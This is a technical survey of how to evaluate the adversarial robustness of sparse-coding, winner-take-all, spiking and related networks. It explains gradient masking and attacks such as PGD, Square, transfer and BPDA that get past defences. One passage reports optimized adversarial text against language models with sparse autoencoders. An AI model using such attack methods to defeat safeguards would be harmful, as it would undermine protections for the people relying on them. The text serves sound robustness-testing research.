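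Inhibition bends this surface. In the two-unit example, while unit 2 is silent, unit 1's response depends only on x₁. Once unit 2 is active, raising x₂ by 1 lowers unit 1's output by 0.75, so x₁ must rise by the same amount to compensate. The line of equal response therefore bends away from the origin, and the neuron responds less to inputs that do not match its preferred pattern.

A gradient attack on a single neuron moves perpendicular to its equal-response surface. If the surface is flat, the attack moves parallel to the neuron's weights. If the surface bends away from the origin, the attack moves towards the weight vector and then along it, which makes the input look more like the neuron's dictionary element. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks on LCA networks would have to add visible features of the target class.

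They first measured the bending in networks trained on patches of natural images. They tested 100 neurons, each on 600 two-dimensional slices through the space of images, with 900 inputs per slice. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices relevant to the data, and bent more when the dictionary was more overcomplete.

Paiton and colleagues then attacked classifiers for MNIST and for a grayscale version of CIFAR-10. One group of networks had an LCA first layer, trained without labels, and the other had ordinary leaky ReLU layers. They matched the two groups on the number of trainable weights, accuracy, and how well the networks' confidence reflected their accuracy. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation. It followed the gradient towards a random wrong class and stopped when the network assigned that class a probability of 90%.

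The LCA network required a larger average change in all but one of the two-layer comparisons. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and in networks with deeper classifiers. On MNIST, the altered digits often resembled the target class, and one attack turned a 1 into something like a 3. The changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs had no clear meaning.

The distance to 90% confidence includes how far the attack travels past the decision boundary. With two classes, 90% confidence requires a score about 2.2 past the boundary. Dividing the score by 10 would make the attack go ten times as far past the boundary, even though the boundary hasn't moved. Matching confidence on ordinary images reduces this problem but does not rule it out on altered images. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how the curvature affects the decision boundary. The attack also didn't search for the shortest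 route, and it could have taken a longer route because the silent units gave it no gradient.

### The encoder-gap certificate

Sulam and colleagues avoid these problems by proving a lower bound on the boundary distance. Their model feeds the exact sparse code, which may include negative activations, into a linear classifier. The proof uses the encoder gap, which measures how far inactive units are from becoming active.

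For each unit i, compute

λ − |Dᵢᵀ(x − Da)|

This is zero for an active unit and normally positive for a silent one. The encoder gap τₛ(x) is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these values, where s is the number of units the certificate allows to be active. At least p − s of the p units therefore have this much room before they become active.

Suppose an attacker changes the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ν. The proof has three steps:

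1. The reconstruction also moves by at most ν. The match between a dictionary element and the reconstruction error can therefore change by at most 2ν, and if τₛ is greater than 2ν, those p − s units stay silent.
2. The old and new codes then differ in at most s places, so the difference between them has a length of at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ). The constant ηₛ, which must be below 1, measures how far any s dictionary elements are from being perpendicular.
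3. The classifier can turn that change into a loss of at most c · ν/√(1 − ηₛ) in the leading class's margin, where c is the greatest distance between two classes' weight vectors.

If the leading class's margin over the next is ρ, the prediction cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min{τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c}

In the two-unit example, unit 2 has a gap of 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. Allowing only one active unit gives a certified radius of 0.02, far below the true boundary distance of 0.24. Allowing both units to be active removes the gap condition, and the margin term gives a certified radius of 0.18. But an overcomplete dictionary must keep some units inactive, and no gap can exceed λ, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2.

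For large dictionaries ηₛ is generally too hard to compute, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the overlaps between elements. This makes the certificate easy to compute but looser. In a test on artificial data, PGD changed no predictions within the certified radius.

Sulam and colleagues also trained models with 256 dictionary elements on MNIST and calculated certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. They plotted the results for 200 digits but did not state the values. Because the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2, certified accuracy must be zero beyond a radius of 0.10 for the model with λ = 0.2 and beyond 0.15 for the one with λ = 0.3. Within those limits, they describe the results as comparable to randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier's average behaviour under added noise.

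Gradient masking cannot produce a certificate like this, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack failing. However, the proof gives little support to the idea that inhibition makes the network robust. Greater overlap between dictionary elements raises ηₛ and weakens the guarantee, and Sulam and colleagues penalized overlap during training. In LCA, all the inhibition comes from overlap, and without it the network becomes a layer of thresholded units that do not interact. Paiton and colleagues' argument depends on that interaction, whereas the guarantee comes from the threshold and the classifier's margin.

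The threshold's role fits a result in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*. Dai and colleagues found that adjusting the balance between sparsity and reconstruction at test time made their networks much more robust to corruptions and adversarial changes.

### LCANets and LCANets++

In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) put an LCA layer at the front of convolutional networks that classify photographs and recognize actions in video. The LCA networks were much more accurate than standard ones on corrupted images. In conference slides, Teti reports that the LCA networks were also competitive under an attack that only queried the model, but not under PGD with full access. *LCANets* concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", which use full knowledge of the model.

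The query attack alone would have made LCANets look robust. According to Teti's slides, earlier studies of sparse coding front ends mostly computed attacks on standard convolutional networks, with little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. The slides include Paiton and colleagues' study in this group, but Paiton and colleagues describe an attack on the LCA network itself. The attack path they plot starts roughly perpendicular to the neurons' equal-response lines, which suggests that the gradient passed through the competition between neurons.

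Teti and colleagues describe their own attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. PGD's success shows that its gradients were useful. They also report that adding an LCA layer to adversarially trained networks significantly increased robustness to corruptions and attacks. Confirming that result requires stronger attacks, since k-WTA also appeared to improve adversarial training until Tramèr and colleagues averaged over nearby inputs.

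In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) tested whether several LCA layers work better than one. They trained small networks to distinguish recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop", and attacked the numerical features that describe each recording's sound spectrum. The ordinary network had two convolutional layers. LCANet had one LCA layer at the front, and LCANet++ replaced both convolutional layers with LCA layers. The table gives accuracy at two max-norm limits.

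| Network | Unmodified | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 43.9% | 1.7% | 38.2% | 2.5% |
| LCANet | 93.9% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| LCANet++ | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.4% | 58.8% | 56.7% |

The network with one LCA layer was less robust to PGD than the ordinary network. The network with two seemed far more robust, but its results show signs of gradient masking. At the larger perturbation limit, LCANet++ kept 56.7% accuracy under PGD but only 41.4% under FGSM, although PGD should do at least as much damage. Tripling the limit also lowered accuracy under PGD by only about two points. Guessing among three words would give about 33% accuracy, so even the FGSM result means the network can have little robustness at the larger limit.

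Dibbo and colleagues do not state whether their gradients passed through the lateral inhibition. Some gradient must have passed through the first LCA layer, or PGD could not have reduced LCANet's accuracy to 0.5%. But the gradient computation could have omitted the inhibition, or inactive units in the second layer could have kept PGD from finding useful directions. Backpropagating through every solver step, with several random starts, would help distinguish these explanations.

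The black-box test of LCANet++ used an attack too weak to reveal gradient masking. It transferred attacks from a substitute network trained on the target's outputs. At a perturbation limit of 0.05, these attacks left the ordinary network with 86.0% accuracy, even though PGD had reduced it to 2.5% at 0.03. Random noise of the same nominal size lowered accuracy slightly more, to 85.6%.

### Sparse components and sparse autoencoders

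Sparsity can also limit an attacker without competition between units. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary principal component analysis with a sparse version in which each component uses only about 5% of the pixels. Both are fixed linear projections, so neither can saturate or mask gradients with a threshold. A small ReLU network then classifies the result.

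If the final classifier is linear, the distance to the decision boundary is exactly m/‖Wᵀu‖₁ in the max norm and m/‖Wᵀu‖₂ in the Euclidean norm, where W is the projection, u is the classifier's weight vector and m is the score's margin above zero.

Sparsity improves robustness mainly in the max norm. Suppose two components each have a Euclidean length of 1, with one spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit image and the other over 39. The absolute values of their weights add up to 28 and about 6.2. With the same margin, an input would be about 4.5 times as far from the decision boundary in the max norm if the classifier used only the sparse component instead of only the dense one, but the Euclidean distance would be the same.

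In Steunou and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, accuracy under FGSM with a max-norm limit of 0.1 stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At a limit of 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse components and near chance with ordinary ones. The two kinds of component performed similarly under small Euclidean attacks on MNIST. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, sparse components helped against Euclidean attacks too.

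On the same two-class task, the sparse method had only a slight advantage under the gradient-free Square attack. The ReLU network after the projection could have masked some gradients, or Square, with 5,000 random queries, might have been too weak to reveal the full difference.

Sparse autoencoders produce a simpler kind of sparse code, using a single layer of ReLUs and no rounds of inhibition. A linear layer then reconstructs the original activations from the code. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into language models without changing the models' weights, then measured the effect of optimized adversarial text.

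In a model with 8 billion parameters, gradients at successive attack steps became more alike. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. The gradients also covered slightly fewer dimensions, and the attack's final loss was 31% higher. The design causes some of this narrowing because only active units can pass a gradient back. With 11 active units, the gradient at each text position can span at most 11 dimensions, in a layer that may have thousands.

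Adversarial text also transferred less well between models with autoencoders. Under a gradient attack, the median transfer success rate was 8.75% between unmodified models and 2.65% between models with autoencoders. Under an attack that doesn't use gradients, the rate fell from 15.25% to 5.35%.

Saiyed and colleagues conclude that gradient masking isn't responsible, because gradients flow through the autoencoder. That isn't enough to rule out masking, since k-WTA networks also pass gradients that are of little use to an attacker. The drop in the gradient-free attack's success is better evidence, because masking could not have caused it. But the gradient attack had probably not run for long enough. When Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of steps to 1,500, text optimized against the 8-billion-parameter model with its autoencoder succeeded against the original model on 64% of 50 prompts,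 up from 24%.

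## Transfer attacks and attacks that only query the model

Masking a network's gradients does not directly hinder an attack that does not use them. If such an attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed within the same perturbation limit, the PGD evaluation overestimated the network's robustness, either because the gradients hindered PGD or because the evaluator ran it badly. If the attack finds nothing new, the decision boundary may be far from the inputs, or the attack may have been too weak.

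A transfer attack uses the gradients of a different network. A score-based attack submits many altered copies of an image to the target and compares the class scores. A label-only attack also submits altered copies but uses only the predicted class.

### Gradients from a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a second network, the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the target. This can work because networks trained for the same task often misclassify the same altered images.

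Transfer works best when the substitute is nearly identical to the target but easier to attack. Brendel and Bethge's low-gain copy of a saturated network was such a substitute, with the same weights and only a different slope. A separately trained network matches the target much less closely, so a transferred attack often has to change the input much more than a direct attack does, as Tramèr and colleagues note.

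Evaluators often attack the original network and then test the resulting images on the same network with a defence added. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that the defended network can pass this test and still have adversarial examples if its weaknesses differ enough from the original's.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Most claims for brain-inspired layers are well below that. The Hebbian network's claimed accuracy was 21.5% and the standard k-WTA network's was 13.1%, so a typical transfer attack could fail to lower either figure even if the true robust accuracy were zero.

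### Batch normalization in the substitute

The 50% figure is only a rule of thumb, and the choice of substitute matters a lot. Benz and colleagues found that normalized networks are easier to attack directly and make worse substitutes. The table gives the average success rate of a repeated FGSM attack on six target networks.

| Substitute | With batch normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50-layer residual network | 74.2% | 90.3% |
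| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual network | 71.4% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 16-layer VGG | 77.4% | 89.1% |

The effect can be much larger for a single target. Adversarial images made with the normalized 50-layer network fooled an Inception network, which has a different design, 34.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for images made with the version without normalization. The Inception network's apparent robustness therefore depends on whether the network used to make the images has normalization.

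If an evaluator tests a batch-normalized network by attacking a separately trained copy of it, the copy also uses batch normalization, so its adversarial examples will tend to transfer poorly. This poor transfer can easily be mistaken for robustness. A comparison of two designs made this way could favour the normalized one even though direct attacks show that it is weaker.

Benz and colleagues argue that the fragile features they think make normalized networks vulnerable also transfer less well. They found that transfer improves sharply early in the substitute's training and then slowly declines, so stopping the training early helps.

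### Nine defences under black-box attack

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, including k-WTA, using substitute models trained to imitate each one. Their attacker starts with some of the target's training images and replaces the original labels with labels obtained by querying the target. The attacker trains the substitute on these labels, shifts each image along the sign of the substitute's gradient, adds the shifted copies to the collection and queries the target for labels again. The collection doubles each time, so 50,000 images become 400,000 by the fourth and last round of training.

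The substitute was a small convolutional network without normalization or k-WTA layers. Of six attacks on the substitute, the strongest was a version of iterative FGSM with momentum. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images altered by this attack that each target still classified correctly.

| Attacker's share of the training images | Ordinary network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
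| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| 100%, with the original labels | 38.4% | 38.5% |

k-WTA gave essentially no protection in any row and did much worse than no defence in several. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy on unmodified images, which they trace to a difference between programming libraries. But that accuracy was only 5.3 points lower, while the gap under attack reached 25.8 points. The result fits Tramèr and colleagues' suggestion that k-WTA's jumps create extra adversarial examples, although on Fashion-MNIST the two networks stayed within six points of each other.

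The ordinary network's column shows that a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Gradient attacks typically reduce the accuracy of undefended networks like this one to about 0%, yet it kept 79.3% accuracy against the attacker with the least data. Even the strongest attacker left the k-WTA network at 13.5%, which would not have refuted the 13.1% that Xiao and colleagues published for a different k-WTA network.

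Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network on CIFAR-10. One of the exceptions, The Odds Are Odd, which rejects inputs that look manipulated, beat the undefended network by 31.9 points under the strongest attacker in the table. But Tramèr and colleagues had already attacked this defence using its gradients, and they fooled the classifier every time without triggering the detector.

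Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that only query the target because a little randomness is enough to disrupt them, and several of the defences are random. That reason doesn't apply to k-WTA, which is deterministic.

### Finite differences

A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient with finite differences in random directions, as described in the section on winner-take-all layers. Changing one value at a time also works, but it takes 3,073 queries per gradient for a 32-by-32 colour image, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 values.

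Whether estimating the gradient from queries gets around masking depends on the step size. For example, the staircase function from the first section rounds each input up to a multiple of 1/255. When it is placed in front of the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. A step of 0.0001 in x₁ nearly always stays on one stair, so the estimated slope is also zero. A step of 0.05 crosses about a dozen stairs and gives an estimate between 2.8 and 3.2, close to the slope of 3 without the staircase.

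Finite differences are harder to use on a saturated output, because every difference is zero if the score has rounded to exactly 1 throughout the area the attacker samples. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) accordingly lists finite-difference methods among the attacks that masking can defeat.

### The Square attack, step by step

Square doesn't estimate a gradient. It makes random changes to the image and keeps the ones that help. The max-norm version works as follows:

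1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by the full limit ε at random. Query the target and record the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Its size follows a fixed schedule.
3. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε, choosing one sign at random for each colour channel.
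4. Query the target again. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the target misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, the square's area halves after queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If the square initially covers 5% of a 32-by-32 image, its side shrinks from seven pixels to one by query 2,000.

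Step 4 depends only on which of two margins is lower, so multiplying all the logits by a fixed positive number doesn't change Square's decisions unless rounding makes the margins equal. Jumps alone don't stop Square either, because it compares the values on both sides. This is how it reduced NormOut's accuracy to 0% when PGD had left it at 84.8%.

Square can still miss adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them, so a failed attack on sound features, for example, would be weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on photographs. They also prove that a variant of random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but the proof only covers smooth losses, and such a point need not be an adversarial example.

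### Attacks that see only the label

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, usually one far from the original. It then moves along the decision boundary in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label, and gradually approaches the original image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that the changes it finds are often as small as those from the best gradient attacks, but that it takes many more queries. (This also makes label-only attacks useful for measuring boundary distance.)

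Pure rescaling cannot affect a label-only attack. If two deterministic models agree on the label of every input, a label-only attack run with the same random numbers makes the same queries to both and finishes at the same image. A defence that resists Square but not a label-only attack has changed its scores without moving its decision boundary far enough to stop the label-only attack.

### Warning signs

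Comparing several attacks on the same network can reveal masking even when none of them is very strong.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | PGD can take the same step and then improve on it |
| A query attack beats PGD | Full access includes everything a query attacker can see |
| Random noise finds errors that PGD missed | Blind sampling should be the weakest search |
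| Robust accuracy rises with the size limit | A larger limit allows every smaller change |
| Accuracy stays above guessing at a max-norm limit of 0.5 | The attacker can turn every image the same grey |

Averages can hide the second and third signs, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparing attacks image by image. Suppose PGD fools 60 of 100 images and Square fools 40, including 25 that survived PGD. The averages look normal because PGD fools more images, but the two attacks together fool 85, so robust accuracy is at most 15%, not the 40% measured with PGD alone.

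A warning sign means that the gradient attack could do better, and gradient masking is only one possible reason. PGD may also have had the wrong step size, too few steps or no random restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square can outperform gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, so the evaluator should tune PGD before concluding that the layer masks gradients.

### Random Logit Scaling

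Rescaling can also defeat score-based attacks if the scale changes with every query. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies a trained network's logits by a new random positive number on each query, which changes the scores but never the prediction.

Suppose the true class leads by 2 and Square tries a change that leaves this lead the same. If m happens to be 0.5, the reported lead is 1, and Square accepts the change as a big improvement. A later change might cut the true lead to 1.5, but if m is then 6, the reported lead is 9 and Square discards the change. One small draw of m can set the lowest reported lead so low that later changes rarely beat it, even when they reduce the true lead.

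On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, drawing m between 0.5 and 1,000 cut Square's success rate on an 18-layer residual network from 100% to 43%. In another test with the same range, the success rate was 44.5% after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% after 10,000. The rate barely rose because Square's search had stalled. The defence leaves every label unchanged, so every input is exactly as far from the decision boundary as before. Dashtbani and colleagues, however, say that small increases like this suggest "genuine robustness against the attack".

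Averaging repeated queries of the same image restores much of the attack's success. With 100 queries per step, Square succeeded on 72% to 74% of images, depending on the range of m. A score-based attacker may be able to do better. The defence's stated threat model gives the attacker the scaled logits, and the difference-of-logits ratio from the section on saturation cancels m. An attack that used this ratio as its margin would need no averaging.

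Label-only attacks avoid the problem. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not effective against these attacks and report no test against them. The outcome is predictable without one, because the attack would receive the same labels as it would from the undefended network. The defence does increase the number of queries an attacker needs, since label-only attacks typically take thousands where Square takes dozens. That may matter to a company selling access to a model, but the defence doesn't increase boundary distance.

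The same paper shows that query attacks, like gradient attacks, sometimes need adapting to the defence. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, makes the reported loss rise and fall in a wave, so that progress often looks like failure. Square succeeded on 45.8% of images against this defence, and on 81.4% when Dashtbani and colleagues made the attack reverse direction after ten failed attempts in a row.

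### Choosing the substitute and the query budget

For a transfer test, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a substitute as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to a standard network, the same network without those layers is a good substitute, and so is an adversarially trained network. Images that fool several substitutes with high confidence are more likely to transfer. Benz and colleagues' results suggest also trying a version without normalization, and Mahmood and colleagues' results support training the substitute on labels the target assigns.

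An evaluator with full access to the target can often do better by attacking an edited copy of it. For sigmoid units, the edit is to lower the gain. For k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues suggest attacking a network that keeps more of its units active and transferring the resulting images to the sparser one, but they leave the experiment to the reader.

A budget of 10,000 queries per image is a reasonable start for Square. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000, compared with 100 to 1,000 steps for a gradient attack on small photographs. It advises doubling the budget to see whether the success rate rises. Random Logit Scaling shows that the rate can stay flat because the attack is stuck, so it is worth sending the target the same image twice first. If the scores differ, the model is random, and resisting a plain run of Square is weak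 evidence of robustness. This is the case for some randomized ensembles.

The evaluator should also run the same attack, with the same budget and perturbation size limit, on an ordinary network trained on the same data. If that network still classifies 79% of the attacked images correctly, as Mahmood and colleagues' did against their weakest attacker, a similar score for the defended network is no evidence of robustness.

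## Replacing the backward pass (BPDA)

An attacker with full access can also leave the network alone and change only how the attack computes its gradient. Backpropagation has two stages. The forward pass computes each layer's output in turn, and the backward pass works back from the loss, multiplying by each layer's derivative. If one layer's derivative is zero, undefined or misleading, the attacker can use another function's derivative in its place. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a troublesome layer f, it works as follows:

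1. Choose a differentiable function g whose output is close to f's.
2. Run the forward pass through the real network, including f.
3. In the backward pass, use g's derivative where f's would go.
4. Move the input along the resulting gradient, as in PGD, and repeat.

The real forward pass gives the network's actual predictions and the correct activations for computing the later layers' derivatives. When Athalye and colleagues used g in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step's direction is only approximate.

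### A staircase score

Suppose a classifier computes s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, as before, but outputs

0.3 × floor(s/0.3),

where floor rounds down to a whole number. At (2, 1), s is 5 and the output is 4.8. The output is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the output is negative exactly when s is negative, so the decision boundary is still the line s = 0, at a distance of 1.

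The simplest substitute is the identity, g(s) = s, which has a slope of 1. The backward pass then gives (3, 4), the right direction. Each step of length 0.3 lowers s by 1.5, and the real output goes from 4.8 to 3.3, 1.8, 0.3 and −1.2, so the attack succeeds on the fourth step. This attack needs no second test on the original network, unlike an attack on an edited copy, such as a saturated network with reduced gain.

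### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

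The identity was a good enough substitute for defences that compress an image or reduce its number of brightness levels, since the result looks much like the original. BPDA also helped where a derivative existed but was useless. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, involves such a long computation that its gradients vanish. BPDA reduced its claimed robust accuracy from 46% to 9%. BPDA only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, a similar method for handwritten digits, fooling the classifier on 45% of images.

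Thermometer encoding is the closest of the nine to a thresholding layer. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, in which entry k of l is 1 if the value is above k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used this substitute for each entry:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding the substitute up to a whole number gives the real entry. The substitute's slope is 1 for levels the pixel has passed and 0 for the rest. For a pixel at 0.66, the slope is therefore 1 for the first six entries, which can't increase, and 0 for the seventh, which switches on just above 0.7.

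On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm limit of 0.031, BPDA with this crude substitute cut accuracy to 0%, whereas the designers' own attack had left 50%. At about half that limit, BPDA left only 1%. The designers also trained a network against their own attack and reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA cut to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. As with k-WTA, training against a weak attack had produced a network that resisted only weak attacks. Adversarial examples transferred from a standard adversarially trained network had already lowered the 80% to 67%, which was a warning sign.

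### A quantized sparse coding front end

In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) combined a top-k rule, a threshold and quantization in one defence. They attacked it with several substitutes for the backward pass, which illustrates how hard it is to finish such a test.

The front end divides a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels and compares each patch with the 500 elements of a learned dictionary, which gives one coefficient per element. It keeps the T coefficients with the largest absolute values (T is 15 in the main design), without the repeated rounds of inhibition used in LCA. A threshold then removes weak coefficients, and the front end keeps only the signs of the rest, scaled by a fixed number for each element. A small network turns this code into an image-sized output, which an ordinary classifier labels. Training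 uses only unmodified images.

Part of the design limits the attacker regardless of which gradient the attack uses. With a max-norm limit of ε, an attacker can change the coefficient of element d by at most ε‖d‖₁, where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries. The threshold is three times this amount, so no coefficient that passes it can reverse its sign, and only coefficients with magnitudes between two and four times the amount can cross it. The attacker can still switch these on or off, or change which coefficients are in the top 15.

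The sign step has a slope of zero, so Bakiskan and colleagues replaced it in the backward pass with either the identity or a smooth step, and the smooth step worked better. For the top-T rule, they passed gradients either through only the 15 coefficients it keeps or through the next-ranked ones as well. Among the larger sets, the top 2T generally gave the strongest attack. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the best attack on the main front-end design left 37.33% accuracy, compared with 43.27% for adversarial training. The front end did better than adversarial training on unmodified images (85.45% versus 79.41%) and under a Euclidean limit of 0.6 (60.47% versus 52.09%).

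The attack settings suggest that the 37.33% is too high.

| Gradients pass through | Random starts | Steps per start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 1 | 1,000 | 57.13% |
| Top 15 | 10 | 40 | 46.89% |
| Top 30 | 10 | 40 | 44.55% |
| Top 15 | 100 | 40 | 38.43% |
| Top 30 | 100 | 40 | 37.33% |

Going from 10 starts to 100 lowered accuracy by seven or eight points, with no sign of levelling off. A single run of 1,000 steps was a much weaker attack than ten runs totalling 400 steps. The attack's success seems to have depended more on where it started than on the gradient it followed, so more starts would probably find more adversarial examples.

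The best substitute also varied with T. With 100 starts and T = 20, passing gradients through the top 20 left 32.63% accuracy, while passing them through the top 40 left 37.25%. For T = 5, the larger set gave the stronger attack. The two substitutes may well succeed on different images, so combining their results image by image would probably give a lower accuracy than either alone.

Bakiskan and colleagues also averaged gradients over 40 nearby points, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But those points were within one attack step of the image, too close for many coefficients to cross a threshold. The averaging that defeated k-WTA covered a much wider neighbourhood.

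The attacks without gradients are no more conclusive. ZOO, which estimates slopes by changing one pixel at a time, succeeded on only 7% of images because the front end barely reacts to single pixels, as Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge. A label-only attack needed an average Euclidean change of 3.04, compared with 0.88 for adversarial training. That average probably overstates the change needed, because PGD had found successful changes within 8/255 for 56% of the images the network classified correctly, and such changes have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74.

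### When a substitute fails

An earlier version of this front end shows that a failed substitute proves little. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, the same researchers kept the top 50 coefficients and randomly dropped 95% of those. In the backward pass, they first replaced only the sign-and-threshold step, then treated everything before the classifier as the identity. They also built a twin with the same encoder but trained the network after it to reproduce the original image, so the identity is a good substitute for the twin's whole front end.

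The table gives accuracy at 8/255. The third column is accuracy under the attack that uses the smooth substitute, and the last is accuracy under the strongest attack transferred from the twins.

| Version | Unmodified | Substitute for sign and threshold | Identity for whole front end | Transfer from twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 79.48% | 39.53% |
| No random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 76.92% | 34.68% |
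| No sign or threshold step | 81.68% | 38.48% | 74.05% | 37.95% |

In the second row, both direct attacks failed almost completely, though more than half of the images the network classified correctly had adversarial examples within the limit. An evaluator who had tried only those two substitutes would have concluded that the network was nearly invulnerable. The twins also did far better than transfer attacks usually do, because they shared the part of the network that made the direct attacks fail.

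A successful BPDA attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since the real network misclassifies it. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, and a different substitute or more steps or starts might find it.

### Choosing a substitute

For a hard threshold that outputs the activation a above a cut-off c and zero below it, a natural substitute is

a · σ((a − c)/w)

where σ is the sigmoid and w sets the width of the transition. Its derivative includes the effect of switching on. With c = 1 and w = 0.02, a silent unit at 0.98 gets a derivative of about 9.9, and a unit well above the cut-off gets about 1. The identity would give both units 1, and the real layer gives the silent one 0. A substitute like this would suit the threshold in the Hebbian network.

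The substitute's width, w, matters more than its exact formula. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives a substitute by averaging finite differences across a threshold over random shifts. If the shifts are normally distributed, the substitute is a bell curve centred on the threshold with the same standard deviation. This suggests initially setting w to the distance that a perturbation within the size limit typically moves the activation. A much narrower substitute misses units that the attack could switch, and a much wider one gives weight to units that the attack can't reach.

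A top-k rule is a threshold that moves with the other activations. The easiest remedy is to pass gradients to the runners-up as well as the winners. In the earlier two-unit example, the activations were 1.00 and 0.99, the outgoing weights were 2 and −3, and the real gradient was (2, 0). Including the runner-up gives (2, −3). Moving against this gradient lowers the first activation and raises the second, so their order swaps after a distance of about 0.0072, almost the shortest possible. If the second weight were 5, a swap would raise the score, and moving against the substitute gradient (2, 5) would correctly avoid it. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a smooth substitute would work against k-WTA.

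Divisive normalization is differentiable, but Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can supply a more useful derivative even for differentiable layers. The obvious replacement holds the divisor constant, as in the earlier correction to the gradient of s/(1 + ‖x‖). Its direction is exact only when the boundary is at zero. If the boundary is at 1, the direction is off by about 7 degrees at the nearest boundary point, where the real derivative is exactly right. A network may use the normalized value either way, so it makes sense to run the attack with both derivatives.

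Errors accumulate when the attacker has to replace every layer, which was Xiao and colleagues' argument for k-WTA. Suppose each of 16 substitutions independently rotates the gradient to a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the correct direction. The similarities roughly multiply, leaving about 0.19. This is poor, but much better than a random direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images, which would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. An attack with many steps can still make progress with such a gradient, as long as the errors don't all point in the same direction. Replacing only the problematic layers keeps the gradient more accurate.

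### Spiking networks and their surrogate gradients

Spiking neural networks have this problem in every layer. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time in a membrane potential and outputs 1 when the potential reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Researchers train spiking networks by replacing this derivative with a surrogate gradient, usually a smooth bump centred on the threshold. BPDA makes the same kind of replacement, and an ordinary gradient attack on a spiking network also uses the surrogate.

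*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* points out that the surrogate has no effect on a trained network's output. Changing the surrogate therefore cannot move the decision boundary, so if two surrogates give different robust accuracies for the same trained network, the higher figure overstates its robustness.

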